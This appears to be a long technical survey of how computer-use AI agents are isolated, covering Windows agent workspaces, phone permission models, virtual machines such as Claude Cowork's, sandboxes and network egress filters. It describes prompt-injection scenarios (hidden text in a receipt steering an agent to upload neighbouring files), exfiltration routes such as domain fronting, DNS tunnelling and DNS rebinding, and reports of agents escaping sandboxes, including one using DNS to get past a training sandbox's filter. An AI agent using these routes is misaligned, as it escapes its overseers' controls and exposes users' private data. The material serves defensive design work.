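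Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, which Microsoft began offering in early form to Windows Insiders, its public testers, in November 2025. It was for agents such as Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in desktop applications while the user works in another session. An administrator has to turn the feature on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

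By default, agents could use every application installed for all users. At first, turning on the feature also let them read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Later test versions ask for consent and let the user choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice appears to cover all six folders together, and many people keep almost all their files in them. An agent that needs one folder of receipts could also get years of correspondence.

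It is less clear whether a finished product now supports this kind of work. In June 2026, Microsoft said that session isolation in MXC, its system for sandboxing agents, would at first support only non-interactive sessions, which suit background programs but not an agent that has to click on windows. The feature needed a test build of Windows, and the preview's documentation still listed it as experimental.

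*Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* (Antipov, 2026) describes a Session Container, included in MXC's October release, that has its own account and desktop and is suitable for long tasks in application windows. This suggests that interactive sessions have shipped, but Antipov doesn't explicitly say that the June restriction has gone. A company that wants to run a clicking agent in a Session Container should first try it on its own version of Windows.

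A separate session has the same drawback as a separate account, because someone has to share files with the agent and log it in to whatever it needs.

### Limiting what the agent sees

An agent can expose private information without clicking on anything it shouldn't. Its screenshots usually go to a model on a provider's servers and become part of the conversation. The agent may later copy a detail from a screenshot into an email or a form.

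*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents pass on information that doesn't belong in the task when they work across personal applications such as email, calendars and to-do lists. In some scenarios, a prohibited item appears next to one the agent needs, and the agent may include both. Others test whether the agent discloses too much in response to a vague request or sends content to an unsuitable recipient. The benchmark scores what the agent does with the information, but by then the screenshot has already exposed the neighbouring item to the model, even if the agent never mentions it.

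*CAPED* (2026) tries to prevent that earlier exposure on phones. Before a screenshot leaves the phone, a filter compares the elements on the screen with the task and withholds private content that the task doesn't require. The researchers tested it on AndroidWorld and on 28 tasks with private information planted on the screen. The filter substantially reduced leaks of the planted information but made the agent somewhat less useful. This shows that such filtering can work, but neither study measured how much private material appears in screenshots of people's own devices. The filter can also misjudge what is relevant and leave a secret visible or hide something the agent needs.

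On Windows, a program can mark its own windows so that screenshots omit them or show a black area instead, while the person at the computer sees them normally. In 2025 the messaging app Signal turned this on by default in Windows 11 to keep chats out of Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen. Only the program that owns a window can mark it, so a user has no simple way to add the protection to an application that lacks it.

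The mark hides a window's image but may not hide its text from an agent that uses the accessibility interface. The window still accepts clicks, so if the screenshot shows what is behind it, the agent may aim at a visible button and click the hidden window instead.

The simplest precaution is to close sensitive applications before the task starts, as OpenAI advises, but notifications can still appear during the task. A banner can add a private message or a one-time login code to the next screenshot. Anyone who can message the user could also put a prompt injection in the screenshot this way. A dialog that opens at the wrong moment can receive a click that the agent meant for something else. Do Not Disturb suppresses most banners but not an application's own dialogs. Capturing only the approved application's window keeps other programs' messages out of the screenshot, and running the agent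 in a separate session keeps the user's notifications on the user's own desktop.

### The expense claim on the screen

Suppose the employee uses Codex on a Mac and approves only the browser. If the agent follows the hidden text in the receipt, it can pick the neighbouring files in the browser's upload dialog and send them to the attacker's site. This involves no other application, so it should not require another app approval.

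In a separate Windows session, the agent's browser can open only what the agent's account can open. If the employee has shared only the receipts folder, the agent cannot open the neighbouring folder, whatever it clicks. But if both folders are in Documents and the employee accepts the consent prompt from Microsoft's preview, the agent can open both.

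## What phone permission systems show

Phones give every app something like its own user account, which takes deliberate effort to set up for a program on a desktop. A newly installed app can access little beyond its own files and must request anything more sensitive from the operating system. For more than a decade, phone makers have also asked ordinary people to approve such requests, and researchers have studied how people respond.

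### A separate identity for every app

Android normally gives each app its own user ID at installation. Its Linux kernel then separates apps much as a desktop separates people with different accounts, so a game cannot open a banking app's files even though the same person uses both.

The kernel also applies SELinux, which labels processes and files and uses a policy that comes with the phone's software to decide which labels may interact. An app can change the ordinary permissions on a file it owns, but not this policy, which also restricts system programs that run as root.

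For some resources, a separate system process checks permissions. To get the phone's location, an app sends a request through Binder, Android's channel for messages between processes. Binder attaches the app's user ID, which the app cannot forge. The system process looks up whether that app has permission and returns the location or an error. By contrast, an agent's harness often checks actions in the same process that handles the agent's input.

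Apps also contact each other through Binder, and a developer can require callers to have a particular permission. Google's engineers describe this as part of Android's design. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) says Android has to balance security, privacy and usability for users with assurances for app developers.

On iOS, ordinary apps share one user account, but a sandbox confines each app to its own storage. Apple controls many special abilities through entitlements, which are entries in an app's digital signature. A system service checks for the required entitlement before responding, and an app cannot add one without invalidating its signature. For personal data such as contacts or location, iOS also prompts the user for permission when the app first requests access.

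Phone owners don't normally have root rights, while the owner of a laptop can usually become an administrator by typing a password. It is therefore harder to persuade a phone's owner to switch these limits off.

### How people responded to permission requests

Until 2015, Android requested all of an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues investigated whether people read and understood the list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched what 25 others looked at while installing apps on their own phones. They asked the second group to find a coupon app, to avoid drawing attention to security.

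In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. Of the 24 people whose installations counted, 4 looked at the permission list, 10 knew about it but ignored it, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read such lists.

The survey also tested how well people understood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 respondents answered all three of their questions correctly. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of all answers contained at least one correct option. Some mistakes came from Android's wording. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card charges as thought it allowed calls.

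Even the researchers did not know, when they wrote a question about the camera permission, that every app could view and edit the photo library without any permission. A user who studied every permission list would not have learned this.

Felt and colleagues did not consider the system a complete failure. A fifth of the people they interviewed could describe in detail a time when permissions led them to cancel an installation. Such people could warn others in reviews, which far more users read.

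Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied how apps used their permissions once they had them. They modified Android to record every request for a protected resource, and 36 people used the modified phones as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75 per cent occurred when nothing on the phone showed that the app was running.

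At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Participants would have blocked 149 of these 423 requests (35 per cent), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In 79 of the 149 cases, the request seemed unrelated to the app's function. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Refusing a request afterwards cannot break an app, so people might refuse fewer requests in practice.

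Asking for permission every time would have been impractical, because apps obtained sensitive data about 5,100 times per person per day. Asking only the first time, as iOS did, misses later changes in circumstances. Someone who shares their location while looking at a map may not expect the app to keep requesting it with the screen off. A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposed using a model to infer when circumstances have changed, so that the phone asks again only then. The most useful clues were which app the person was using and whether the requesting app was visible.

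### Narrower grants and pickers

Later in 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running, so that users could refuse one and still use the app. Both platforms later let people share their location only while using an app, or only once. Android also began withdrawing permissions from apps that people had stopped using. These changes address the problems the two studies found, although the second study probably didn't lead to the run-time prompts, because Google announced them so soon afterward.

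The operating system sometimes narrows a permission after the user has granted it. Android 17 delays access to one-time passwords in text messages for most apps built for that version, even if the user has let them read messages. An app that needs to read delivery notices therefore can't immediately read a bank's login code.

Pickers avoid many permission prompts. As with the desktop's file picker, the system opens its own window, and the app receives only the items the user selects. iOS and Android both have pickers for photos and files, and *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, from Google, describes one for contacts. Felt and colleagues mention an early proposal for this approach, which Roesner and others called user-driven access control.

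Phones are much less strict about where an app sends data. Android grants internet access without asking the user, and iOS normally does too. A photo picker can keep an app from accessing a private photo, but once the user selects a photo, neither system generally controls where the app sends it.

### Android's accessibility services

A screen reader has to read every app's text aloud, which isolation between apps would make impossible. Android therefore lets an app register as an accessibility service. Once the user turns the service on in the settings, it can read the contents of other apps' windows and tap, swipe and type in them. macOS has an equivalent permission. iOS has a built-in screen reader but doesn't give ordinary apps this kind of access.

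The banking trojan Anatsa and the malware Copybara use the same access to spy on login details and other sensitive information, according to Heise's *Android 17*. The user has given them permission to read the banking app's screen, so they don't have to break into the app's storage. Such a service may also be able to tap "Allow" when Android asks whether to give it another permission.

Google has added restrictions gradually. Since Android 13, the system has made it harder to turn on accessibility services in apps from outside an app store. Developers can also mark sensitive parts of their screens so that only services declared as genuine accessibility tools can read them. Heise dates this protection to Android 16 and notes that it is optional, so a banking app benefits only if it uses the marker.

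A test version of Android 17 stopped people who turned on Advanced Protection, a stricter security mode, from granting accessibility access to apps that did not qualify as assistive tools. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), turning the mode on also revoked access from those apps that already had it. This affects legitimate automation apps such as Tasker as well as malware. An independent computer-use agent that relies on accessibility access would presumably lose it too, because Google is trying to reserve that access for assistive tools.

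### Functions that apps declare

Phone makers now offer assistants other ways to use apps. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a system in which developers list what an assistant may ask their app to do. A calendar app might offer a function that creates an event with a title and a start time. Android indexes these functions, and the assistant picks one and fills in the details. The app then carries out the request with its own code.

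Android decides which assistants may do this. The caller needs a special permission. It must also count as a valid agent, as shown by MingWei's (2025) change to Android's source code, *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*. AOSP Books describes the corresponding list of approved agents in the phone's configuration. As of May 2026, only selected testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini, Google's assistant.

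Users gained control later, and it is still incomplete. Google's *AppFunctionManager* documents a setting, added in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, that lets an app support the user's choices at run time. If the developer hasn't adopted it, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default. Users can restrict that access in the settings, but they have to know it exists. Google plans to end this default in a future release.

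Apple's equivalent is App Intents. Apps use it to describe their data and actions to the system, so that Siri and Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, can use them. Siri previously worked only with certain kinds of app, such as calendars and reminders. *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (TWiT, 2026) reports that iOS 27.3 lets almost any app define its own actions, up to about 40 per app. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers could start testing in November and submit finished apps in the spring.

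With App Intents, the developer chooses the available actions and can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm before one runs. Siri cannot use an action that the developer hasn't declared. These declared actions resemble the fixed set of known operations that Zhu and Wang recommended in place of a general shell. But a declared action may not suit the user's request. A function for sending messages will send harmful ones too, unless the app or the system asks for confirmation first.

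### Control of an app's screen

Many apps declare no functions, so Android also lets some assistants operate the screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains the process:

1. The assistant requests a session and names up to six apps. Only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can have the necessary permission.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps.
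3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display. The assistant receives screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can take over at any time.

The assistant gets access to particular apps for one session, unlike an accessibility service. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports that the permission can be set to "always allow", "ask every time" or "don't allow", with asking as the default. In Android source code from a repository run by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, the list of target apps excludes the program that displays permission dialogs. This should keep an assistant from opening that program and approving its own requests, a weakness of agents that control a whole desktop.

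Google also has a list of apps that its assistant, Gemini, is allowed to automate. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) found 114 apps on the version for ordinary Android 17 phones in November, and 20 more on an experimental version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a fake app with the same name doesn't qualify. Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini found the restaurant, chose a portion size and filled the basket, then asked Siddiqui to complete the payment.

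Android enforces which apps the assistant can use, but the pause before payment appears to depend on Gemini. Google says it designed Gemini to alert users before purchases and other sensitive actions, while the Computer Control guide only describes a way for assistants to hand over control. If a prompt injection made the assistant treat a payment as routine, Android might not stop it. Developers of the target apps also have less control under Computer Control than under AppFunctions. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says developers are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

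| Method | What the assistant can do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Call functions that the developer has declared | Android checks the caller, and the app can check the request |
| App Intents | Use actions and data that the developer has declared | iOS passes on the request, and the app can require an unlocked phone or confirmation |
| Computer Control | Tap and type in the chosen apps | Android checks the assistant, the apps and the user's consent, while the assistant decides when to pause |
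| Accessibility service | Read and operate nearly any app | Android asks the user to turn the service on, then checks little about individual taps |

Google is also trying to make agents easier to notice. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found a new settings page for agents that can read information or act in apps, though the page was still empty. Google has also announced an indicator that appears while an agent works in the background, like the one for the camera. These measures can help a user spot an agent that should not be running, but they don't block its actions.

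### Which parts of the phone model suit agents

Separate identities carry over well, for the same reasons that favour giving a desktop agent its own account. But an agent's identity controls only what the agent does directly. When an assistant taps "Order" in a delivery app, the app sends the order with the user's login. The app is still a confused deputy, because Android has checked that the assistant may use it but not that the user wants this meal.

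Phone permission systems assume that an app has a fixed purpose, but a computer-use agent does not have one. An app store can examine an app's package before publishing it, and the signature shows that the phone is running the same package. An agent's signature shows who made the program, but its next action depends on text that nobody has reviewed, such as a restaurant's menu. Requests are also harder for people to judge, because they can't check whether a request fits the app's function. A general agent might plausibly need a location, a contact list or a bank statement for some task, so few requests look wrong by themselves.

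Lasting permissions fit agents poorly for the same reason. A map app will probably need the user's location next year, but an agent that needs a folder of receipts today may have no use for it tomorrow. One-time grants fit better, and Computer Control's sessions already work this way by default, although choosing "Always allow" makes the permission lasting. Asking every time risks approval fatigue, so a single question covering the whole task and naming the apps involved seems a reasonable compromise.

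The way phones control contact between apps only partly works for computer-use agents. Google's example for AppFunctions is a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Android can check that the assistant may call the email app and the shopping app. But between the two calls, the email's contents are in the assistant's conversation history, where app permissions don't apply. If Lisa's email contained a prompt injection, the assistant might copy other private messages into a shopping list that the user shares with flatmates. Agentic browsers have the same problem when they carry data between sites, and labels like SOPGuard's would address it more directly than another app permission.

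Pickers may be the most useful part of the model, if the person does the picking. The employee with the expense claim could select the receipts in a system window before the agent starts, and the agent would receive only those files. The hidden text could still contain a request for the neighbouring folder, but the agent would have no access to it.

On company phones, companies often keep their apps in a work profile, a separate area that they manage. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* reports that Android 17 blocks agents from automating apps there by default, so an employee whose finance app is in the work profile would have to fill in the claim form by hand.

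## Limits set by a virtual machine

Sandboxed commands, separate user accounts and phone apps all depend on a kernel they share with the rest of the device. A virtual machine gives the agent a kernel of its own. The agent can then take over the virtual machine's entire operating system without taking over the user's computer, although it can still reach whatever the user shares with the virtual machine.

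### Why root in a guest isn't root on the host

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, divides the physical computer's memory, processor time and devices among them. Inside each virtual machine, the guest operating system's kernel checks account and file permissions as usual.

The processor helps confine the guest. Every kernel keeps tables that translate the memory addresses its programs use into locations in physical memory. For a guest, the processor translates each location a second time, using tables that only the hypervisor can change. If those tables have no entry for a piece of the host's memory, nothing in the guest can address it. The guest's disk and network card are virtual. When the guest tries to use one, the hypervisor or a helper program on the host receives the request and carries it out or refuses it.

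An agent with root in the guest can read every file there, turn off the guest's firewall and usually load new code into its kernel. None of this changes the hypervisor's tables. The guest's disk is often one large file on the host, so an agent that erases the disk destroys only the contents of that file.

An agent in a virtual machine can affect the host only by using something the host has shared, such as a folder or a network connection, or by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor or its helper programs. For example, it can leave a harmful script in a shared folder for the user to run later. A hypervisor offers a guest far fewer operations than a kernel offers a program, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. But on a laptop, the trusted computing base usually still includes the host's operating system, because the helper programs run on it.

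A hypervisor handles disk blocks, network packets and requests for shared files, so it cannot distinguish deleting a duplicate from deleting the only copy of a contract. It can restrict an agent to one folder, but it cannot limit the agent to deleting only duplicates within that folder.

### Containers, gVisor, micro-VMs and full virtual machines

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for several kinds of isolation. The main difference is which kernel handles the agent's system calls:

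| Type | Kernel that handles the system calls | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The whole kernel, including its network and file code | Preparing the container's files |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | A small set of the host kernel's system calls | Slower file access, and some programs fail |
| Micro-VM | Its own | The hypervisor and a few simple virtual devices | A short start-up, and memory for a second kernel |
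| Full virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and a fuller set of virtual devices, such as a display | A longer start-up, and more memory and disk space |

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and other processes. On Linux it uses the same namespaces as bubblewrap. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* points out that containers share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management, so a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed packet affects every container on the machine. Docker's ordinary containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they run inside a Linux virtual machine, which separates them from macOS, but they still share the virtual machine's kernel.

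gVisor, from Google, intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to reading a file from start to finish. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would rarely notice. Wang and Zheng note that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls, which matters more for programming than for office work.

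A micro-VM is a virtual machine with a small kernel and few devices. Firecracker, a widely used program for running micro-VMs, boots one in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives every agent job its own machine. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host. In a micro-VM, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only the guest, and they still have to break the hardware-enforced boundary to reach the host, as the University of Cambridge explains in its guide to Docker's sandboxes. Microsoft plans to add micro-VMs to MXC, partly because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

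Wang and Zheng object that preparing a container or micro-VM can be too much overhead for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. A computer-use agent can mostly avoid this overhead by keeping one machine running for the whole task. It may need a full virtual machine anyway, because an agent that clicks needs a desktop and many micro-VM products provide only a command line.

No sandbox or virtual machine is certain to contain an agent. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) records that agents have already escaped from them, including from Claude Cowork's.

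### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork is meant for office workers, who often can't judge a shell command in an approval prompt, so Anthropic chose a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement.

The first version ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The guest had its own kernel, file system and list of processes. The only parts of the host visible to it were the workspace folder the user had selected and a folder called `.claude`. Pluto Security reverse-engineered the Mac version and found a 10 GB disk image and a virtual machine with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, which is a large share of an older laptop's resources.

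Cowork mounts the workspace, so a folder on the host appears in the guest's file tree and changes go straight to the real files. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but not change them. Read-write mode also allows changes and deletions. The third mode, read-write-no-delete, allows changes but blocks deletion, which suits an agent that edits documents but doesn't need to delete them. An agent in this mode could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it, so a backup remains useful.

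The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The guest receives a token with fewer rights that is valid for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. An attacker who controls the guest can misuse the token until the session ends or Anthropic revokes it, but cannot take the user's credentials.

If an agent gained root in the guest, the hypervisor boundary and the vsock would most likely be the only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms to survive, since Anthropic says these two guard the mounted workspace. A vsock is a direct channel between a guest and its host that does not use the network. An agent with root can send any request through it, but a program on the host determines which requests to accept.

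Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists network filtering, system call restrictions and a separate user for each session among the virtual machine's controls. An agent with root access could remove any of these controls that the guest's kernel enforces. Anthropic kept the guest's own mechanisms minimal and relies on mechanisms outside the guest for the rest.

### Why Anthropic moved the agent out again

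In Cowork's original design, no program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception, whereas in Claude Code an outside program can. Cowork lost some of this advantage when Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host. The agent loop is the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model and carries out its requests.

The change was meant to improve reliability. Previously, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Now Claude can still answer and use its file and web tools, while shell commands return an error saying that the workspace is unavailable.

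Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the guest to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the guest, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some had to run on the host because they worked with a local database or another program there. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install, and lets company administrators choose which ones to allow.

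According to Anthropic, moving the agent loop to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. That is true of shell commands and scripts, but Claude's built-in file tools and web fetches now run on the host too, where permission checks in the Claude application, rather than the hypervisor, limit them. Claude Code's sandbox has the same gap.

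Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for US government customers, describes file tools that run outside the virtual machine. These tools work in the attached folders by default and ask the user before reading or writing elsewhere. A tired user may approve such a request, whereas a shell command in the guest cannot reach those other places, and nobody can waive that limit during a task. On Windows, the file tools can also read and change files on an attached network drive, which the guest's shell cannot reach. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as Microsoft 365, also run outside the virtual machine and do not follow its list of permitted network destinations.

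The move gives companies one advantage, because their security software can monitor programs on the host but not inside the guest. For an individual user, the main benefit is that Cowork keeps working, and the drawback is that a persuasive prompt injection can reach more tools.

### Sending only the commands to a sandbox

The agent loop can run on the host computer while its file tools act in a sandbox. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes tools that let the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi run on a Mac while their commands run in a separate Linux sandbox. The user chooses which folders the sandbox can see and whether it can change them. The sandbox has no network access unless the user turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts.

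One of the three prototypes imitates an entire PC in software, inside an ordinary program. Another uses Apple's container tool, and the third uses the virtual machine software QEMU. All three accept commands in the same format, so a user can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

Willison considered putting the whole agent inside the sandbox but decided against it, because an agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings. Keeping the agent outside makes the boundary clearer and easier to audit. It also keeps secrets away from the commands. The proxy adds API keys to requests for particular hosts, so a script can use a service without holding its key.

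This works only if the harness sends every operation to the sandbox. Willison's example for Pi turns off the agent's built-in tools, which would otherwise presumably act directly on the Mac. The harness still runs with the user's rights, so an attacker who took it over would be outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's guide to sandboxing Claude Code describes the option of running the whole agent inside the virtual machine. This removes the need to redirect each tool, but it can expose the harness's own login to malicious scripts. Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in its own micro-VM, address this risk with a credential proxy, one of their five layers of isolation.

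### How many developers use a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among those users, 26 (38.2 per cent) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried it. The rate among all users is probably lower, because a third of the 68 worked in security and Prasakis found participants through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech. But the survey may not have counted people who rely on their agent's built-in sandbox as using isolation, since 7 of the 35 said that built-in sandboxing was enough for them.

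Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 11 did not know of a good option. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 complained of having to set up their tools and logins again, 8 had trouble with network connections, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine, so speed does not seem to be the main obstacle.

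Prasakis designed SideKernel, a micro-VM for running Claude Code on a Mac, around these complaints. It works as follows:

1. The user types one command in a project folder. SideKernel starts a new machine with that folder mounted and copies in Claude's skills and plugins.
2. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude login to the agent's requests, so the login does not have to stay in the guest.
3. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it runs a special command in the guest, and the user approves or refuses on the Mac.
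4. The user can cut off the guest's network traffic. The only exception is Anthropic's API, which the agent needs to reach the model and which an attack on Cowork used to take files out.

Some of this convenience adds risk. SideKernel mounts the project folder with full write access, so the agent can change or destroy anything in it. If a program in the guest offers a network service, such as a test version of a website, SideKernel automatically makes that service available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service to the host.

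Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other products in 23 tests, each checking for a useful feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. The developer of one product chose and ran the tests, which favours that product, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The tests checked only for missing features and did not measure start-up time or memory use. SideKernel cannot allow selected websites while blocking the rest, and it does not record which sites the agent contacts. When a file changes on the Mac, programs in the guest do not receive the usual notification, a problem in all five products. A Linux guest cannot run native Mac applications, so an agent in SideKernel cannot test them.

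### A separate machine in the cloud

An agent can also run on a hosted platform instead of the user's own machine. *Tide* (2026) reports that these platforms run each agent in its own micro-VM, because one physical machine serves many customers and a shared kernel would not separate them well enough. The micro-VM contains the harness, the files it works on and the programs it starts. The user can close their laptop while the agent works for hours.

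Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, although existing desktop installations can still run it locally. Each session gets its own sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The agent loop runs inside the sandbox again, while the tokens for the user's connectors stay outside it.

Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents gives a company's agent a complete Windows computer in the cloud, which the company manages like its other PCs. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can discard that computer and start a new one. For an agent that clicks through graphical programs, this works better than a command-line micro-VM because the company can install ordinary Windows programs and give the agent only the accounts it needs. Discarding the computer does not reverse what the agent has done elsewhere, such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

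A cloud machine protects the user's laptop only while the two are separate. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that a cloud session can still use local folders, local MCP servers, Chrome and the desktop's mouse and keyboard through the Claude application on the user's computer. The session can reach these only while the application is open, and the agent's access then depends on permissions in the application, much as in the local version. Any local files the agent opens also leave the device, because Anthropic's servers process them.

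### What the user has to share

The main objection to giving an agent its own account also applies to a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects the user's files, programs and logins by keeping them away from the agent, so the user has to give up some of that protection before the agent can do much of the work.

In Cowork, Claude runs code in a virtual machine but can also act outside it. When it needs something outside, it first looks for a connector, then uses a browser, and finally operates the screen. Pluto Security found that Claude's Chrome extension works in the user's real browser, with the user's cookies and sessions. For screen control, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Anthropic relies on permission for each application, a list of blocked applications and scans for prompt injection.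 These controls also have gaps. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, Chrome may open the page even though the user never approved Chrome. Cowork can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

Anthropic also says in its safety advice for Cowork that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

The objection is strongest when an agent has a virtual machine for its code and the user's real desktop for everything else. The agent can then get around the virtual machine's limits by clicking on the real desktop, where it can reach nearly everything the user can open. The objection is weaker when the agent's whole desktop is inside the virtual machine, because the user can then share one thing at a time, such as by mounting a folder of receipts.

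Sharing resources with a virtual machine one at a time takes work, and some are hard to share. Files are the easiest, since the user can mount one folder or copy a few documents. Programs may need another licence or an operating system that the guest doesn't run. Logins are the most difficult, because the virtual machine limits which accounts the agent can use but not what it does with them. A session in the guest's browser gives the agent the same rights on that website as a session on the host.

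A virtual machine, like a separate account, therefore suits a task with a clear set of inputs better than a task that continues what the user was doing.

### The expense claim in a virtual machine

Suppose the employee runs the agent and its browser in a virtual machine, mounts only the receipts folder, as read-only, and logs in to the finance website in the guest's browser. If the agent follows the hidden text, it cannot reach the neighbouring folder through the shell, the file tools or the browser's upload dialog, even if it has root in the guest. It could still send the receipts to the wrong place if the network allows it, and it could use the employee's login to submit a false claim.

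In Cowork, a shell command in the virtual machine cannot open the neighbouring folder either. But if Claude files the claim using the employee's browser on the host, it may be able to choose the neighbouring files in the upload dialog. Anthropic advises against computer use with applications that hold sensitive financial data, which may rule out using it on the company's finance website.

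## Limits on network traffic, credentials and remote services

An agent with full control of a virtual machine still has to use the network to pay an invoice or send a file to a stranger. A filter can check the outgoing traffic, and the remote service can check the request it receives. Both checks can run on computers the agent doesn't control.

### What a network check can observe

A network check can look at the address on each packet, the name of the site or the whole request. The deeper it looks, the finer its rules can be and the more it costs to run:

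| Depth | What the check observes | Example of a refusal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The numerical address and port of the other computer | A connection to a private address inside the company | Many sites can share one address, and a site's addresses change |
| Domain name | The name of the site, such as api.github.com | A connection to a site that is not on the list | It can't distinguish a download from an upload |
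| Full request | The operation, its contents and the credentials used | An upload to a site that the agent may only read | Somebody has to open the encryption, which breaks some programs |

A firewall that filters by IP address can limit programs without their cooperation. But sites with the same hosting company often share an address, so a rule that allows one site can also allow others. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* argues that even rules about domains are often too coarse to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. Formal sells network security software, but Anthropic's experience with Cowork supports the point.

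Most agent products check domain names against an egress allowlist, a list of the sites that programs may connect to. A program sends a site's name to a proxy, which checks the list and makes the connection if the name is on it. TLS, the protocol behind https, encrypts the rest of the traffic. The name may be false, because the restricted program supplies it. In domain fronting, a program requests an allowed site that shares servers with a forbidden one, then names the forbidden site inside the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to do this, because the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default.

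Even looking up a domain name can leak data. DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, forwards a query for a name it has no stored answer for to a server that the domain's owner controls, so an agent can send out part of a stolen file by hiding it in the name. *Tracekit Box* cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox used DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover, to reach an outside chatbot.

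The owner of a domain can also change its address between the check and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex's proxy reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, and advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to filter traffic at a lower layer as well.

To check full requests, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic, read each request and send it to the site over a second encrypted connection. The agent's programs accept this only if they are configured to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs accept only a particular certificate, so they stop working behind the proxy. The proxy can also read every password and document that passes through it, so it becomes a sensitive part of the trusted computing base.

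### A filter on the machine or a gateway outside it

Claude Code's proxy runs on the user's own computer, outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands have no other route to the network, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. According to Anthropic, this stops plain `ssh` and most database drivers even when their destination is allowed. In OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, by contrast, programs that ignored the proxy settings could still reach the network.

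The security of a filter on the agent's machine depends on the security of that machine. An agent that gains administrator rights can usually change the firewall or stop the proxy, and an agent that can click on the desktop can open an ordinary browser that isn't set up to use the filter.

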